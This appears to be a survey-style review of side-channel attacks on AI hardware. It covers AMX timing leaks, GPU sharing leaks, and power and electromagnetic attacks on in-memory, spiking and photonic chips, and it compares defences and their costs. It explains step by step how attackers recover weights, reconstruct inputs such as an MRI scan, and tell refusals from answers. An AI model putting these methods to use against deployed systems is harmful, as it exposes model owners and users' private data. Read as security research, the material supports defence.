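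The model was also small. The dimensions in the 2025 paper imply only about 9 million weights for a 24-layer expert, not counting the table that converts words into numbers, although a summary panel in the 2026 article lists a billion parameters for the model. The training set for the two-expert model had 784 sentences. A network of this size could nearly memorise them, which would make training examples easier to recognise than in a model trained on billions of sentences.

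An attack with 81% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms. This one recognised 78% of training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of other examples. If an attacker tested 1,000 records, of which 10 were in the training data, the attack would correctly flag about 8 records and wrongly flag about 158 at those rates. Repeating the measurements would reduce timing noise, but it wouldn't remove the false alarms from records that the model handles easily despite not having been trained on them. A positive result for a single document would therefore be weak evidence in a copyright lawsuit.

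GATEBLEED most threatens models that run on AMX and vary their work with the input. If a model does the same work for every input, an attacker can still learn when it runs and for how long, but there is no early exit or choice of expert to detect. The attack doesn't apply to GPUs, where many large models run. Kalyanapu and colleagues found more than a dozen places in popular AI software where the code uses AMX only under certain conditions. One library, for example, uses it only when processing more than one input at a time. The team notes that an attack needs such code, but that finding the code doesn't show an attack would work.

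Even when experts are the same size, other shared hardware can still reveal which ones a model used. On an ordinary processor, Ding and colleagues moved part of each DeepSeek expert out of main memory, waited for the model to produce one token, and timed how long each part took to load. The parts that loaded quickly belonged to experts the model had just used. A similar attack used a GPU's cache of recent memory addresses.

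The choice of experts revealed a lot about the text. Of the model's 1,664 experts, 353 were used significantly more or less for prompts about the common cold than for prompts about haemophilia. For liver cancer and colon cancer, the number was 85. The team reports that it used these patterns to infer private details in synthetic health records with 99.8% success and to reconstruct the model's responses with 92.8% success.

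These attacks need more access than GATEBLEED does. The attacker must study the model in advance and, for the two reloading attacks, share the memory that holds its experts. A service that never shares this memory between customers would block those two. Another version reads the GPU's performance counters, but a provider can restrict access to them. The results are still a good reason not to assume a mixture-of-experts model is safe just because its experts are all the same size.

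### Finding zeros among the weights

AMX timing can also reveal something about the weights. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that the unit works faster when its matrices contain zeros, probably because it skips some work. A program with 1,000 multiplications took about 54,000 cycles with no zeros, 46,000 when half the entries were zero and 39,000 when all of them were.

In this case, the attacker sends the model inputs and times the replies, which doesn't require sharing a core with it. Each input is a random pattern of zeros and non-zeros, and the attacker also sends the opposite pattern. A non-zero value adds time only if it is multiplied by a non-zero weight, so the slower pattern probably has more non-zeros that line up with non-zero weights.

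Suppose the four weights are 0, 5, 0 and 2. An input with non-zeros in the second and fourth positions gives two non-zero products, while the opposite input gives none. The first input should be slower, so the attacker adds a point to those two positions. An input with non-zeros in the first and second positions gives one non-zero product, and so does its opposite, so the attacker learns nothing from that pair. Over many rounds, the second and fourth positions are non-zero in the slower input much more often than they are zero, while the first and third are non-zero about as often as they are zero.

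With this method, the team found every zero among the weights for 64 inputs in 50 minutes. After five minutes, the success rate was only 60%. The network had a single layer, which made the task much easier. In a deeper network, the attacker would control only the first layer's inputs, and the reply time would combine the work of all the layers. The attack doesn't recover the values of the nonzero weights. It would reveal most about a model whose developers had set many weights to zero to save computation, because the positions of the zeros are then part of the design.

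### The price of hiding AMX activity

Lenovo has released a firmware update for its servers that removes the two deepest power-saving stages. This mainly helps against attacks over a network, which need long delays because random variations in network traffic hide short ones. Kalyanapu and colleagues had used the 20,000-cycle delay to read a server's memory over a network at one bit every 15 seconds, or about 32 minutes for a 128-bit key. Their attack also required code on the server with a Spectre-type flaw, which lets an attacker make the processor briefly run instructions it should have skipped.

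The update doesn't stop an attacker on the same core, who can still easily distinguish 50 cycles from 600 or 6,000. According to the 2026 article, local membership inference still works after the update.

A more complete fix would make the wake-up time independent of what the previous program did. The processor could hold AMX in one power state all the time, or the operating system could switch the unit off whenever one program takes over from another. The next program would then always find the unit cold, whether or not the previous one had used it. The 2025 paper gives these costs:

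| Fix | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AMX fully awake | Up to 12% | None |
| Hold it in the first power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Hold it in the second stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Keep it in the deepest stage | None | 35% |
| Switch it off between programs, fewer than 10 switches per second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Switch it off between programs, about 1,000 switches per second | 11.6% | 30% |

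The team calls this a trilemma between performance, power and privacy. With its factory settings, AMX is fast and saves energy, but its timing leaks information. Keeping the unit powered up removes the timing signal but wastes energy, while keeping it in a low-power state makes every use slow.

How serious the conflict is depends on how often the server switches between programs. In NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, a 2025 press release about the research, team member Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz called the slowdowns and extra power use of such fixes "unacceptable in production AI deployments". In its 2026 article, the team instead recommends switching AMX off between programs as a defence with acceptable overhead. The measurements support the later view for servers that rarely switch, but the overhead is harder to dismiss for those that switch hundreds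 of times a second.

Switching the unit off between programs also leaves the network attack on memory possible. It may make THOR easier too, because Dizani and colleagues could measure the effect of zeros clearly only when AMX was in a cold state. They recommend keeping the unit powered on, which would address both leaks but uses the most energy, increasing power use by between 2.59% and 12.33%.

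Three detectors that look for suspicious processor activity caught GATEBLEED only 6% to 10% of the time, compared with 63% to 100% for other timing attacks. The attacker mostly waits and then runs one ordinary multiplication, which leaves little to detect. A cloud provider could prevent the local attack without changing the chip by not giving two customers turns on the same core, although some cores would sit idle when their customers didn't need them.

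### Shared GPUs and other accelerators

GPUs can leak information through the way they divide time between programs. By default, an NVIDIA GPU runs programs in turn, giving each a time slice. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim et al., USENIX Security 2026) reported that a slice lasts at most about 2.1 milliseconds on the three consumer cards tested, but ends sooner if the program has less to do.

The attack runs an empty loop that needs 2.5 milliseconds of GPU time. This is slightly too long for one time slice, so the GPU pauses the loop, runs the other program and then finishes the loop. If 3.2 milliseconds have elapsed by the end, the attacker subtracts the loop's 2.5 milliseconds and about 0.2 for overhead, and concludes that the other program ran for 0.5 milliseconds. Thousands of these measurements show a pattern that depends on what the other program is doing.

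The team used these patterns to work out which of 20 well-known image models a victim was training. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 94.4%. The attack still worked when the victim trained on images that the attacker had not used in preparation. With background programs running, the score fell to about 86% if their number was the same during preparation and attack. If the number changed, the score fell to 50% in the worst case, still far better than guessing among 20 models. The attack can only identify models that the attacker has profiled in advance, and it doesn't recover weights.

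Giving every program a time slice of the same fixed length would remove most of this signal, but it would leave the GPU idle when a program has less to do. NVIDIA told the team that such leaks are hard to eliminate without significantly reducing performance. For sensitive work, it recommended confidential computing or Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides a server GPU into partitions with their own processing units and memory.

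MIG prevents the time-slice attack if the attacker and victim are in different partitions, but partitions can still leak information in other ways. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found a leak between partitions on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. After the GPU reads a region of the processor's memory 256 times, the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory. The partitions share this driver, so a program in one partition can trigger moves of its own data and detect when another partition's activity delays them.

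The team used these delays to identify which of 20 language models was running, with up to 94% accuracy. When they prepared the attack on one cloud provider's machine and tried it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%. They also estimated how many tokens a small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. These attacks relied heavily on signals from a program starting up or shutting down, so they may work less well against a service that keeps its model loaded between requests.

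NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue because it is coarse and because customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require the attacker and victim to share NVLink. Customers who follow NVIDIA's advice to use MIG are better protected than those who share time slices, but some information still leaks on this hardware.

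Customers who each have a whole GPU may still share other parts of a server. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) put the attacker and victim on separate GPUs that used the same main memory. The attacker's program repeatedly read its own data and timed the reads. The reads slowed down when the victim's GPU wrote to many different parts of main memory, as it did when a language model kept some of its working data there.

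The attacker could infer how long the model spent generating an answer from the length of the slowdown, and ranked answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). For models that refuse requests with short messages, the attacker could also tell refusals from answers with up to 95.5% accuracy, averaged over the two categories. But the full attack failed on about a third of newly started victim programs, and the signal was too weak to use when the model ran on common production software that sent data to memory in short bursts. Placing the two customers on separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the leak.

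GPUs can also leak information through the links between them. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and Nazaraliyev (2025) measured timing leakage over NVLink, including between virtual machines on Google's cloud. They used this leakage to recognise what the 3D graphics program Blender was rendering.

These attacks reveal much less than a probe that recovers a model's weights. *CloakLM* (2026) describes timing attacks over shared connections as limited to coarse properties like a model's size or architecture. The comparison is fair for a company worried about model theft, but it is less reassuring for users, because an attacker who detects a refusal can infer that someone asked for something forbidden without seeing the question.

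There is less evidence for other cloud accelerators. There seems to be no comparable public study of timing leaks between customers who share Google's TPUs. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) demonstrates an attack on FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure. The attacker builds a sensor on one part of the chip to measure the power draw of an AI accelerator on another part. But Amazon currently rents each of its cloud FPGAs to one customer at a time, so this attack would become a practical concern there only if Amazon began to divide a chip between customers.

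## Leakage from neuromorphic chips and chips that compute in memory

Researchers have reconstructed a medical image from the power draw of a fabricated in-memory chip, and recovered weights from the electromagnetic radiation of spiking neurons on an FPGA. But no one seems to have published measurements of side-channel leakage from a well-known neuromorphic chip such as Intel's Loihi or BrainChip's Akida. Most of the other evidence on these two classes of chip comes from simulations.

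A simulation contains only the noise and manufacturing flaws researchers put into it. An FPGA gives real measurements, but a circuit built on one has a different layout and usually runs more slowly than it would on a dedicated chip. Measurements on a fabricated chip are the best evidence, although a laboratory prototype may lack circuits that would surround it in a product. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, sorted research from 2014 to mid-2026 in a similar way and found few measurements on fabricated chips.

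### Separating one weight from the rest

Analog in-memory arrays store weights as conductances, so the current through a cell depends on its weight. If the chip applies 0.2 volts to a single row, a cell of 50 microsiemens passes 10 microamperes and a cell of 10 microsiemens passes 2. Anyone who could measure the current through one of these cells would know its weight.

In normal use, many rows are active at once and their currents add up. If these two cells share a column and both rows receive 0.2 volts, the column carries 12 microamperes. Cells of 40 and 20 microsiemens, or two cells of 30, would give the same total. An attacker who controls the inputs can measure each cell separately by switching on one row at a time.

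The columns are harder to separate. Each row crosses all the columns, so switching on a row sends current down every column, and the power supply carries the sum. The converters at the ends of the columns obscure the signal further. They are large, so several columns usually share each one in turn. They also use over 80% of the system's power, according to *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023), so a power trace mostly shows many converters working at once.

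Wu and colleagues got around this by assuming that someone in the supply chain had added a hardware Trojan, a small malicious circuit that stays inactive until it receives a particular input. In their scenario, an attacker later buys the device and sends it an image containing the trigger pattern, which makes the Trojan divert the current away from every converter except one. The attacker then sends an image with one dark pixel to select a single row, so the remaining converter handles the current of a single cell.

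This type of converter produces pulses that come faster as the current increases. The attacker finds the pulse rate in the power trace and compares it with a library of reference traces to estimate the weight.

In simulations of a small digit classifier, the attack recovered more than 90% of the weights with each of four kinds of memory, provided the converter was precise enough. With one kind, making the converter two bits more precise raised the share from 64.1% to 97.1%. The attack missed some weights because their current was too small to produce pulses, but with a 5-bit converter, the copy's accuracy was still within 2.65% of the original's.

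The simulations included noise and manufacturing variation, but they are weak evidence about chips without a Trojan. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that extracting weights from such chips would probably be harder.

An attacker may not need to know individual weights. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a simulated attack by Merkel and Su that uses the power draw of a whole array to estimate how sensitive the network's errors are to its inputs. The attacker then designs inputs that the network will misclassify, without seeing any of its training data.

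Resistive cells also keep their weights when the power is off, so a thief could open the chip and probe the cells directly, though probing can damage neighbouring cells. Wu and colleagues note that encrypting the weights before shutdown prevents this attack. Encryption doesn't stop a power attack on a running chip, because the chip must keep at least one layer of weights unencrypted to compute with it.

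### A brain scan from a fabricated chip

Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026) report the best measurement so far in *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro*, which they describe as the first power side-channel analysis of a fabricated analog in-memory chip. Their test chip stores 6-bit weights in an array of 256 rows and 32 columns, using SRAM, an ordinary type of on-chip memory. It adds up charge on capacitors instead of currents through resistive cells.

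The team ran a network that classifies MRI scans and tried to reconstruct a scan from the chip's power draw. This was easier because the chip processes each 8-bit pixel one bit at a time, starting with the least significant. An input bit of 0 produces only zeros, which leave the capacitors at their resting voltage of 0.45 volts. An input bit of 1 pulls a capacitor to 0 or 0.9 volts wherever the weight has a non-zero bit, so the chip draws more current when the input contains more 1s.

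This means the attacker doesn't need to know the weights. They record the current through a small resistor on a supply line and take the largest peak in each step as an estimate of the share of 1s. They scale the peaks to between 0 and 1, multiply each by the place value of its bit, and add the results. Suppose part of the scan has a uniform brightness of 200, or 11001000 in binary. Ideally, the scaled peaks would be 1 in the steps worth 8, 64 and 128, and 0 in the other five, which gives 200. Repeating this at every position builds up the image.

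On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the reconstructed scan scored 0.71 using one supply line and 0.68 using another. Even a reconstruction from the exact share of 1s would have scored only 0.92, probably because each estimate mixes pixels from a 3-by-3 patch. Unlike the attack on Google's Edge TPU, this method has no generative network that could invent realistic details, so the visible structures in the picture must have come from the power trace.

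Each reconstruction uses a recording of one pass through the network's first layer. The paper doesn't report whether the team averaged repeated passes to reduce noise. This matters because a clinic's device would normally process a patient's scan only once, so an attack that needed hundreds of passes would be much harder to carry out.

The scores are for a single image, and the team did not try to recover weights. A finished product would probably have other circuits running at the same time, which would make the signal noisier. Still, the experiment shows that a real analog array can leak private data to someone who can reach the chip's supply pins.

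### Weights from a digital array

Some in-memory chips do arithmetic digitally. They multiply bits inside the memory and sum the results in an adder tree, a circuit that adds numbers in stages until one total remains. *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated attack on a small design of this type with 4-bit weights.

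The attacker first switches on one weight at a time and sorts the power traces into five groups, for weights with zero, one, two, three or four 1-bits. This identifies 0 and 15 immediately, because no other 4-bit number has zero or four 1-bits. To tell the rest apart, the attacker switches on an unknown weight together with a known one. The numbers 7, 11, 13 and 14 all have three 1-bits, for example, but adding 1 separates them:

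| Unknown weight | 7 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum after adding 1 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Sum in binary | 1000 | 1100 | 1110 | 1111 |
| Number of 1-bits in the sum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The attack recovered every weight, but the simulation had no noise. Mir and colleagues argue that the patterns are clear enough to survive noise on a real chip, but they did not test this. Also, the published design they used as a model has 64 adder trees, and a power measurement of the whole chip would combine the signals of all the trees running at the same time.

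Protecting such a chip could take much more area and energy. Sorrentino and colleagues report that, of two defences Mir's team simulated in 2026, one increased the circuit's area by 44% and its energy use by 89.8%, and the other increased them by 214% and 356%. Saving energy is the main reason to compute in memory, and the second defence in particular could cancel that benefit.

### How spikes tie power to data

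Engineers call a simple spiking neuron, which adds weights to its state until it passes a threshold, an integrate-and-fire neuron. (In a "leaky" version, the state also falls gradually between spikes.)

Suppose the threshold is 10 and the neuron has two inputs, with weights 3 and 5. A spike on the first input raises the state from 0 to 3. If nothing arrives in the next clock cycle, the state stays at 3 and the neuron draws very little power. A spike on the second input raises the state to 8, and another on the first raises it to 11, so the neuron fires and resets its state to 0.

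The number of spikes determines how many additions a neuromorphic chip performs, so its total power draw shows how active the network is. The size of each change in power can also reveal a weight, because it depends on how many bits flip when the weight is added to the running sum. If the sum is 3, adding a weight of 5 changes it to 8 (0011 to 1000 in binary) and flips three bits, while adding a weight of 4 changes it to 7 (0111) and flips only one. Correlation power analysis (CPA) can exploit this difference just as it does in an ordinary accelerator.

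Spiking activity can vary a lot between similar inputs. Sorrentino and colleagues cite an attack in which small changes to images produced 1.7 to 2.5 times as many spikes and used 1.4 to 2.2 times as much energy. That attack was meant to waste energy, a threat that *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) also examines. Because energy use depends on the input, an eavesdropper can also measure it to draw conclusions about the input.

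### Recovering the weights of spiking neurons

In *Side-Channel Analysis of Integrate-and-Fire Neurons within Spiking Neural Networks*, Probst, Brosch and Sigl tested how well CPA works on real measurements. They built a layer of 100 neurons on an FPGA, opened the chip's package and recorded its power draw and electromagnetic radiation at the same time.

The attacker sends spikes to two of a neuron's inputs in varying orders. Each weight has 4 bits, so there are 256 possible pairs of weights. For each pair, the attacker predicts how many bits of the neuron's state will flip in the 20th clock cycle. By then, different sequences have led to very different states.

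The power measurements revealed nothing useful, even with 2 million traces. All 100 neurons respond to the same spikes at once, and each has its own weights, so when an attacker targets one neuron, the other 99 act as noise. On tensor cores, parallel threads helped the attacker because 16 of the results depended on the same weight. A simulation without measurement noise gave a similar result. With 100 neurons, the attack cut the uncertainty from 8 bits to 2 or less (about four candidates or fewer) in only 4.4% of cases.

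With a small probe above a single neuron, about 2,000 electromagnetic traces were enough to identify the correct weights, and about 200 were enough for the threshold. The attacker recovers the weights first, then sends enough spikes to make the neuron fire and uses the weights to test which threshold best fits the signal afterwards.

The attacker may not be able to find the exact threshold. If a neuron's weights are 20 and 30, its state moves in steps of 10, so the attacker can't tell a threshold of 45 from one of 42. But the neuron would behave identically with either threshold, so the attacker's copy works just as well.

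Other conditions also favoured the attack. The FPGA ran at 1 MHz, the weights were random, and the threshold was so high that no neuron fired during the attack on the weights. The attacker must also find a good probe position for each neuron, which takes longer as the network grows. Probst and colleagues explain how to attack deeper layers by using the recovered neurons to predict the next layer's input. They report similar results for those layers but do not show them, and the experiment they describe has only one layer.

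In an expanded version of the paper, Probst, Brosch and Sigl (2025) strengthened the attack by combining several moments from each trace. They also tested shuffling and masking on the FPGA and reported that both defences work but have limitations.

An attacker may still learn about a network's activity by measuring the whole chip's power, but will probably need a closer probe to get exact weights. Sorrentino and colleagues describe another FPGA experiment, by Goswami, Das and Suri, on a larger image-recognition network. The power draw revealed how many neurons were firing and gave some information about whether weights were positive or negative.

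### Analog neurons and flexible circuits

A neuron can also be an analog circuit that stores its state as a voltage on a capacitor. In *SCANN*, Nagarajan, Roy and colleagues (2023) simulated a network with two layers of three such neurons. Each spike caused a pair of peaks in the supply current. The peaks were taller for spikes produced by the neurons than for spikes arriving from outside, so the current trace showed when each layer fired.

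The time a neuron takes to fire depends on its threshold, its connections and the size of its capacitor. The attacker can therefore compare the spike timing and average power with those of simulated or specially made networks with known settings. Average power rose steadily with the number of neurons per layer, so it is a good indicator of a layer's size. The attack doesn't reveal individual weights, but it narrows the search for them by estimating what share of the connections have a high resistance.

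The reference measurements apply only to one input pattern and one way of connecting the neurons. The largest network that Nagarajan and colleagues simulated had ten neurons per layer, while a practical one has hundreds.

In *FlexSpy*, Sapui, Pal and Tahoori (2026) simulated spiking circuits on thin, flexible material, which manufacturers could use in health monitors worn on the skin. These circuits have little packaging or shielding, and all their parts share a power supply. Their attack inferred the category of the input from the supply current alone, with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also estimated how often each layer fired, but did not attempt to recover individual weights.

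The team compared the spiking circuits with flexible circuits whose signals change smoothly. The AUC was 0.90 for the spiking circuits and 0.82 for the others. This supports the idea that, at least in this technology, spikes make leakage worse because each one switches on a distinct set of connections and shifts the current by a recognisable amount.

Designers can make these shifts harder to recognise. Sapui and colleagues randomised the timing of spikes and added small currents to balance those of the active connections. At the most exposed point in the circuit, the leakage score, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.55 without defences, 0.43 with random timing, 0.22 with balancing and 0.17 with both. Across six datasets, the defences reduced leakage by 50% to 70% and increased power use by 7% to 9%.

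In *SCANN*, Nagarajan and colleagues propose adding dummy neurons that fire at random. Adding 10% more neurons shrank the differences in average power but raised power use by about 10%. Both teams reduced the signal without eliminating it, so an attacker with more traces might still succeed.

### What is still unmeasured

The studies differ both in the strength of their evidence and in what the attacker recovered:

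| Study | Target | Evidence | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Analog in-memory array with a Trojan | Simulated | More than 90% of weights |
| Mir and colleagues | Digital in-memory array | Simulated, without noise | All weights |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Analog spiking neurons | Simulated | Layer size and general properties of the weights |
| Sapui and colleagues | Flexible spiking circuits | Simulated | Input category and firing rates |
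| Probst and colleagues | Digital spiking neurons | Measured on an FPGA | Weights and thresholds |
| Wilhelmstätter and colleagues | Analog in-memory array | Measured on a fabricated chip | Input image |

None of these attacks recovered weights from a fabricated chip. Sorrentino and colleagues also list a study by Roy and Shanbhag that used simulations and a prototype in-memory chip based on magnetic memory, but they describe the chip's leakage as only partially characterised.

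Sorrentino and colleagues identify a gap in applying these attacks to neuromorphic platforms such as Loihi and IBM's earlier TrueNorth. The gap matters more for Akida, because BrainChip sells it for small devices that an attacker could own. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* cites a demonstration of attacks on Loihi that use misleading inputs to cause wrong answers. These attacks test the network's reliability and don't show what the chip leaks.

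The lack of a published attack is weak evidence that these chips are safe. Their neurons also respond to spikes, so their power draw should depend on the data to some extent. But the figure of 2,000 traces may not hold for them, since a commercial chip may be faster, more densely packed and harder to probe than the FPGA.

The existing results are also hard to compare. Sorrentino and colleagues found no widely adopted threat models, which specify what an attacker knows and can do, and no standard set of benchmarks. For example, Probst and colleagues let the attacker choose the input spikes, while Wilhelmstätter and colleagues let the attacker only watch. Two teams could both report halving leakage, yet their defences could offer very different protection if one team tested against a much weaker attacker.

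### Does device variability protect the weights?

Manufacturing leaves supposedly identical resistive memory cells slightly different, and the same cell can also behave differently from one write to the next. This randomness might hide the weights, but Sorrentino and colleagues caution that studies of such devices often report variability or noise without defining what an attacker knows or wants.

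A cell meant to have a conductance of 50 microsiemens might have 47. At 0.2 volts, it would pass 9.4 microamperes instead of 10, which is still easy to distinguish from the 2 microamperes of a 10-microsiemens cell. Variation of this size could hide the difference between cells meant to have 50 and 48 microsiemens, but it would disturb the chip's own arithmetic by just as much. A network that works well despite such errors would probably also work well in a thief's slightly inaccurate copy.

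In simulations, the leakage mostly persists despite variation in the hardware. Wu and colleagues still recovered more than 90% of the weights after including differences between cells, writes and converters. Nagarajan and colleagues simulated 1,000 random variations of their circuit, and the median power still rose with the neurons' threshold and layer size. In *FlexSpy*, spike activity accounted for about 88% of the information about the input's category, and differences between individual devices for about 12%.

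The fabricated in-memory chip leaked despite real manufacturing variation. But it used SRAM and capacitors, which probably vary less than resistive cells, so the result may not hold for resistive memory.

Variation between chips can help the defender if the attacker has to practise on one chip and attack another. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest increasing this variation by using smaller transistors in the part of the neuron that leaks most. In their simulation, the median power then stayed nearly the same whatever the weights were. They warn that this could make the network less accurate. Variation may also help an attacker, because it can hide the effects of a hardware Trojan.

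The survey concludes that spiking networks are not inherently private, contrary to the claim that they naturally protect the privacy of their training data. Sorrentino and colleagues cite software tests in which membership inference worked less well on spiking networks than on ordinary ones. But in BrainLeaks, researchers used a spiking network's outputs to reconstruct recognisable examples of what it had learned. The survey also notes that nobody has systematically tested the privacy of spiking networks on deployed neuromorphic hardware.

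### Flipping bits and unscrambling weights

Attackers can also make a chip compute wrongly, a technique called fault injection. NeuroHammer, an attack that Staudigl and colleagues simulated in 2022, targets arrays of resistive memory. It adapts Rowhammer, in which a program flips bits in ordinary memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. In NeuroHammer, repeated electrical pulses heat a cell, and the heat spreads to its neighbours and can change what they store.

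According to Sorrentino and colleagues, the simulated attack flipped 70% of the targeted bits with fewer than 10,000 accesses. If those bits belonged to a network's weights, the network could give wrong answers. A later simulation of computers that use this kind of memory for other data showed that one flipped bit could expose a secret RSA key.

Nobody has confirmed NeuroHammer on a physical array. The result depends heavily on the spacing of the cells, their materials and how heat moves between them, and the simulation assumed the cells behave without randomness. Sorrentino and colleagues therefore treat it as a sign of a possible problem. A chip designer could check the risk by sending the same pulses to a real array and counting the errors.

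Some designers try to protect stored weights by scrambling them, a method called obfuscation. In a scheme by Zou and colleagues, for example, the chip inverts the bits of certain columns, and a secret key records which ones. A thief who reads the memory without the key gets the wrong weights.

CiMSAT, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, attacks this type of defence without measuring power or radiation. It uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. In a typical SAT attack, the attacker gives a working chip an input and observes the output. Any key that would have produced a different output must be wrong, so each test rules out more keys. Small errors in an analog chip's output could rule out the correct key, so CiMSAT allows for some inaccuracy.

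Wang and colleagues tested 176 set-ups based on 14 obfuscation techniques. Sorrentino and colleagues report that CiMSAT undid the obfuscation in 90% of the set-ups within 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) and in 98% within about a day. The recovered models regained high accuracy on two standard image-recognition tests.

This was a test of the algorithm, and no model was stolen from a commercial chip. But shielding and electrical noise wouldn't stop such an attack, since it relies on the chip's ordinary outputs. The attack works because the key never changes, so the attacker can keep narrowing down the possibilities. Sorrentino and colleagues conclude that obfuscation with a fixed key is not enough on its own, and that designers need to test their defences against both physical measurements and this kind of logical attack.

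## What is known about the security of photonic processors

Nobody appears to have published a measured attack that steals weights or inputs from a photonic AI processor. Existing research mostly covers how an attacker could make such a chip give wrong answers, and relies heavily on simulations. But the way the chips calculate suggests where secrets could leak, and many of the most likely places are electronic components.

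### From binary numbers to light and back

A weight begins as a binary number in ordinary electronic memory. A digital-to-analog converter turns it into a voltage, which sets an interferometer or a microring. A converter also turns each input into a voltage, which drives a modulator, a device that sets the strength of a light beam. After the light has passed through the interferometers or rings, a detector turns it into a current, and another converter turns the current into a binary number. Ordinary digital circuits usually perform the remaining steps, including those between layers.

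An ideal Mach-Zehnder interferometer sends this share of the incoming light to one of its two exits:

share = cos²(θ/2)

Here θ is the phase difference, or how far one half of the beam lags behind the other, with a full wavelength counted as 360°. All the light leaves by this exit when θ is 0° and by the other when θ is 180°. To multiply 0.8 by 0.25, the chip can send in a beam of strength 0.8 and set θ to 120°, so that 0.2 leaves by this exit. For negative weights, the chip can subtract the light at the second exit from the light at the first. At 120° the shares are 0.25 and 0.75, which gives a weight of −0.5.

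In a mesh of interferometers, the beams interfere with one another, so each weight depends on the phase settings of many interferometers, and changing one setting affects many weights. To find the settings, software first splits the weight matrix into three simpler matrices. The first mixes the beams, the second strengthens or weakens each beam, and the third mixes them again. The software then calculates the phase settings that produce these three steps.

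A microring takes in a beam when a whole number of wavelengths fits around it:

m × λ = n × L

L is the ring's circumference, λ is the wavelength, n describes how much the ring slows the light, and m is any whole number. Heating a silicon ring raises n, which shifts the colour it removes towards longer wavelengths. A ring tuned exactly to a beam removes most of its light, and one tuned slightly off removes less. Each input has its own colour, and each ring holds one weight, the fraction of light it lets through. A detector adds the results by receiving all the colours at once. If the inputs are 0.8 and 0.5 and the rings let through 0.25 and 0.6 of them respectively, the detector receives 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

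Even a small neural network may need many passes through the optical part of a processor. In *SecONN*, Nishida, Midoh and colleagues (2024) simulated a three-layer network for recognising handwritten digits on a mesh that handles 16-by-16 matrices. By their formula, one image needs 945 passes through the mesh, and a digital processor adds up the partial results.

### Where secrets could leak

The leaks that follow are inferences from how the hardware works, not measurements. The clearest candidate is the heater that many silicon chips use to set θ by warming one of the interferometer's two paths. Marchisio, Da Ros and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive model of MZI-based circuits for photonic computing applications*, simulated a chip on which 2 volts across a heater warm the path beneath it by about 52°C and the other path by about 16°C. With their figures for silicon, a 36°C difference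 along a 100-micrometre heater delays the light by about 0.46 of a wavelength, which is enough to move nearly all of it from one exit to the other.

The phase shift is roughly proportional to the heater's power. Suppose that half a wavelength takes 20 milliwatts, a figure chosen for illustration:

| Share of light at the first exit | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase difference | 0° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 180° |
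| Heater power (milliwatts) | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 13.3 | 20 |

A heater's power depends on its setting and stays constant until the setting changes. An attacker could therefore measure the heater's current for seconds or longer and average out noise, whereas a digital circuit leaks in brief pulses when its bits flip.

One power supply usually feeds many heaters, so measuring its output gives only their total power. A mesh with 256 heaters drawing 10 milliwatts each would use 2.56 watts. Changing one share from 0.5 to 0.25 would add 3.3 milliwatts, or about 0.13%. A good instrument could detect that increase but couldn't show which heater had changed. Measuring the total more precisely wouldn't help, because swapping the settings of two identical heaters would leave the total unchanged.

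An attacker would need some way to measure each heater separately. If the controller sets the heaters one after another, each new setting might appear as a separate step in the supply current. A probe on the wires to a single heater would also isolate it, and Nishida and colleagues point out that optical parts are several orders of magnitude larger than transistors. A thermal camera might also work, because the pattern of heat across the chip follows the settings. Marchisio and colleagues closely reproduced a full simulation of that pattern by adding up the contributions of individual heaters, so an attacker might be able to work out each heater's contribution from the pattern.

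Someone who knew the exact power of one heater would still need calibration data to work out its phase setting, because small manufacturing differences give each interferometer a different phase before any heating. If that starting phase is 90°, a share of 0.5 needs no heater power and a share of 0.25 needs only 3.3 milliwatts. On the chip that Marchisio and colleagues modelled, two of the nine interferometers behave in the opposite way to their design. Arnal Martínez, Martínez-Carrasco Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint*, measured two commercial processors with 72 interferometers each and found that the starting phases on both were spread over the full range from 0° to 360°.

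Buying a second chip to practise on would help the attacker, since the phases of corresponding interferometers on the two processors differed by about 30° on average, compared with 90° for unrelated phases. But at 20 milliwatts per half wavelength, 30° is about 3.4 milliwatts, roughly enough to change a share of the light from 0.5 to 0.25, so the attacker would probably still have to calibrate on the victim's own chip.

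An attacker would need most of a mesh's phase settings to calculate any weight reliably. Microring designs look more exposed, because each ring holds one weight.

Other chips, including the processors of the German company Q.ANT, use lithium niobate, a material that responds directly to voltage. Holding a voltage takes very little current, so an attacker should learn little about the weights from the steady power. The drivers, the circuits that supply the voltage, would be a better target, because they have to charge or discharge the modulator whenever a value changes, and the size of that pulse depends on the old and new voltages. The converters at both ends would also remain targets.

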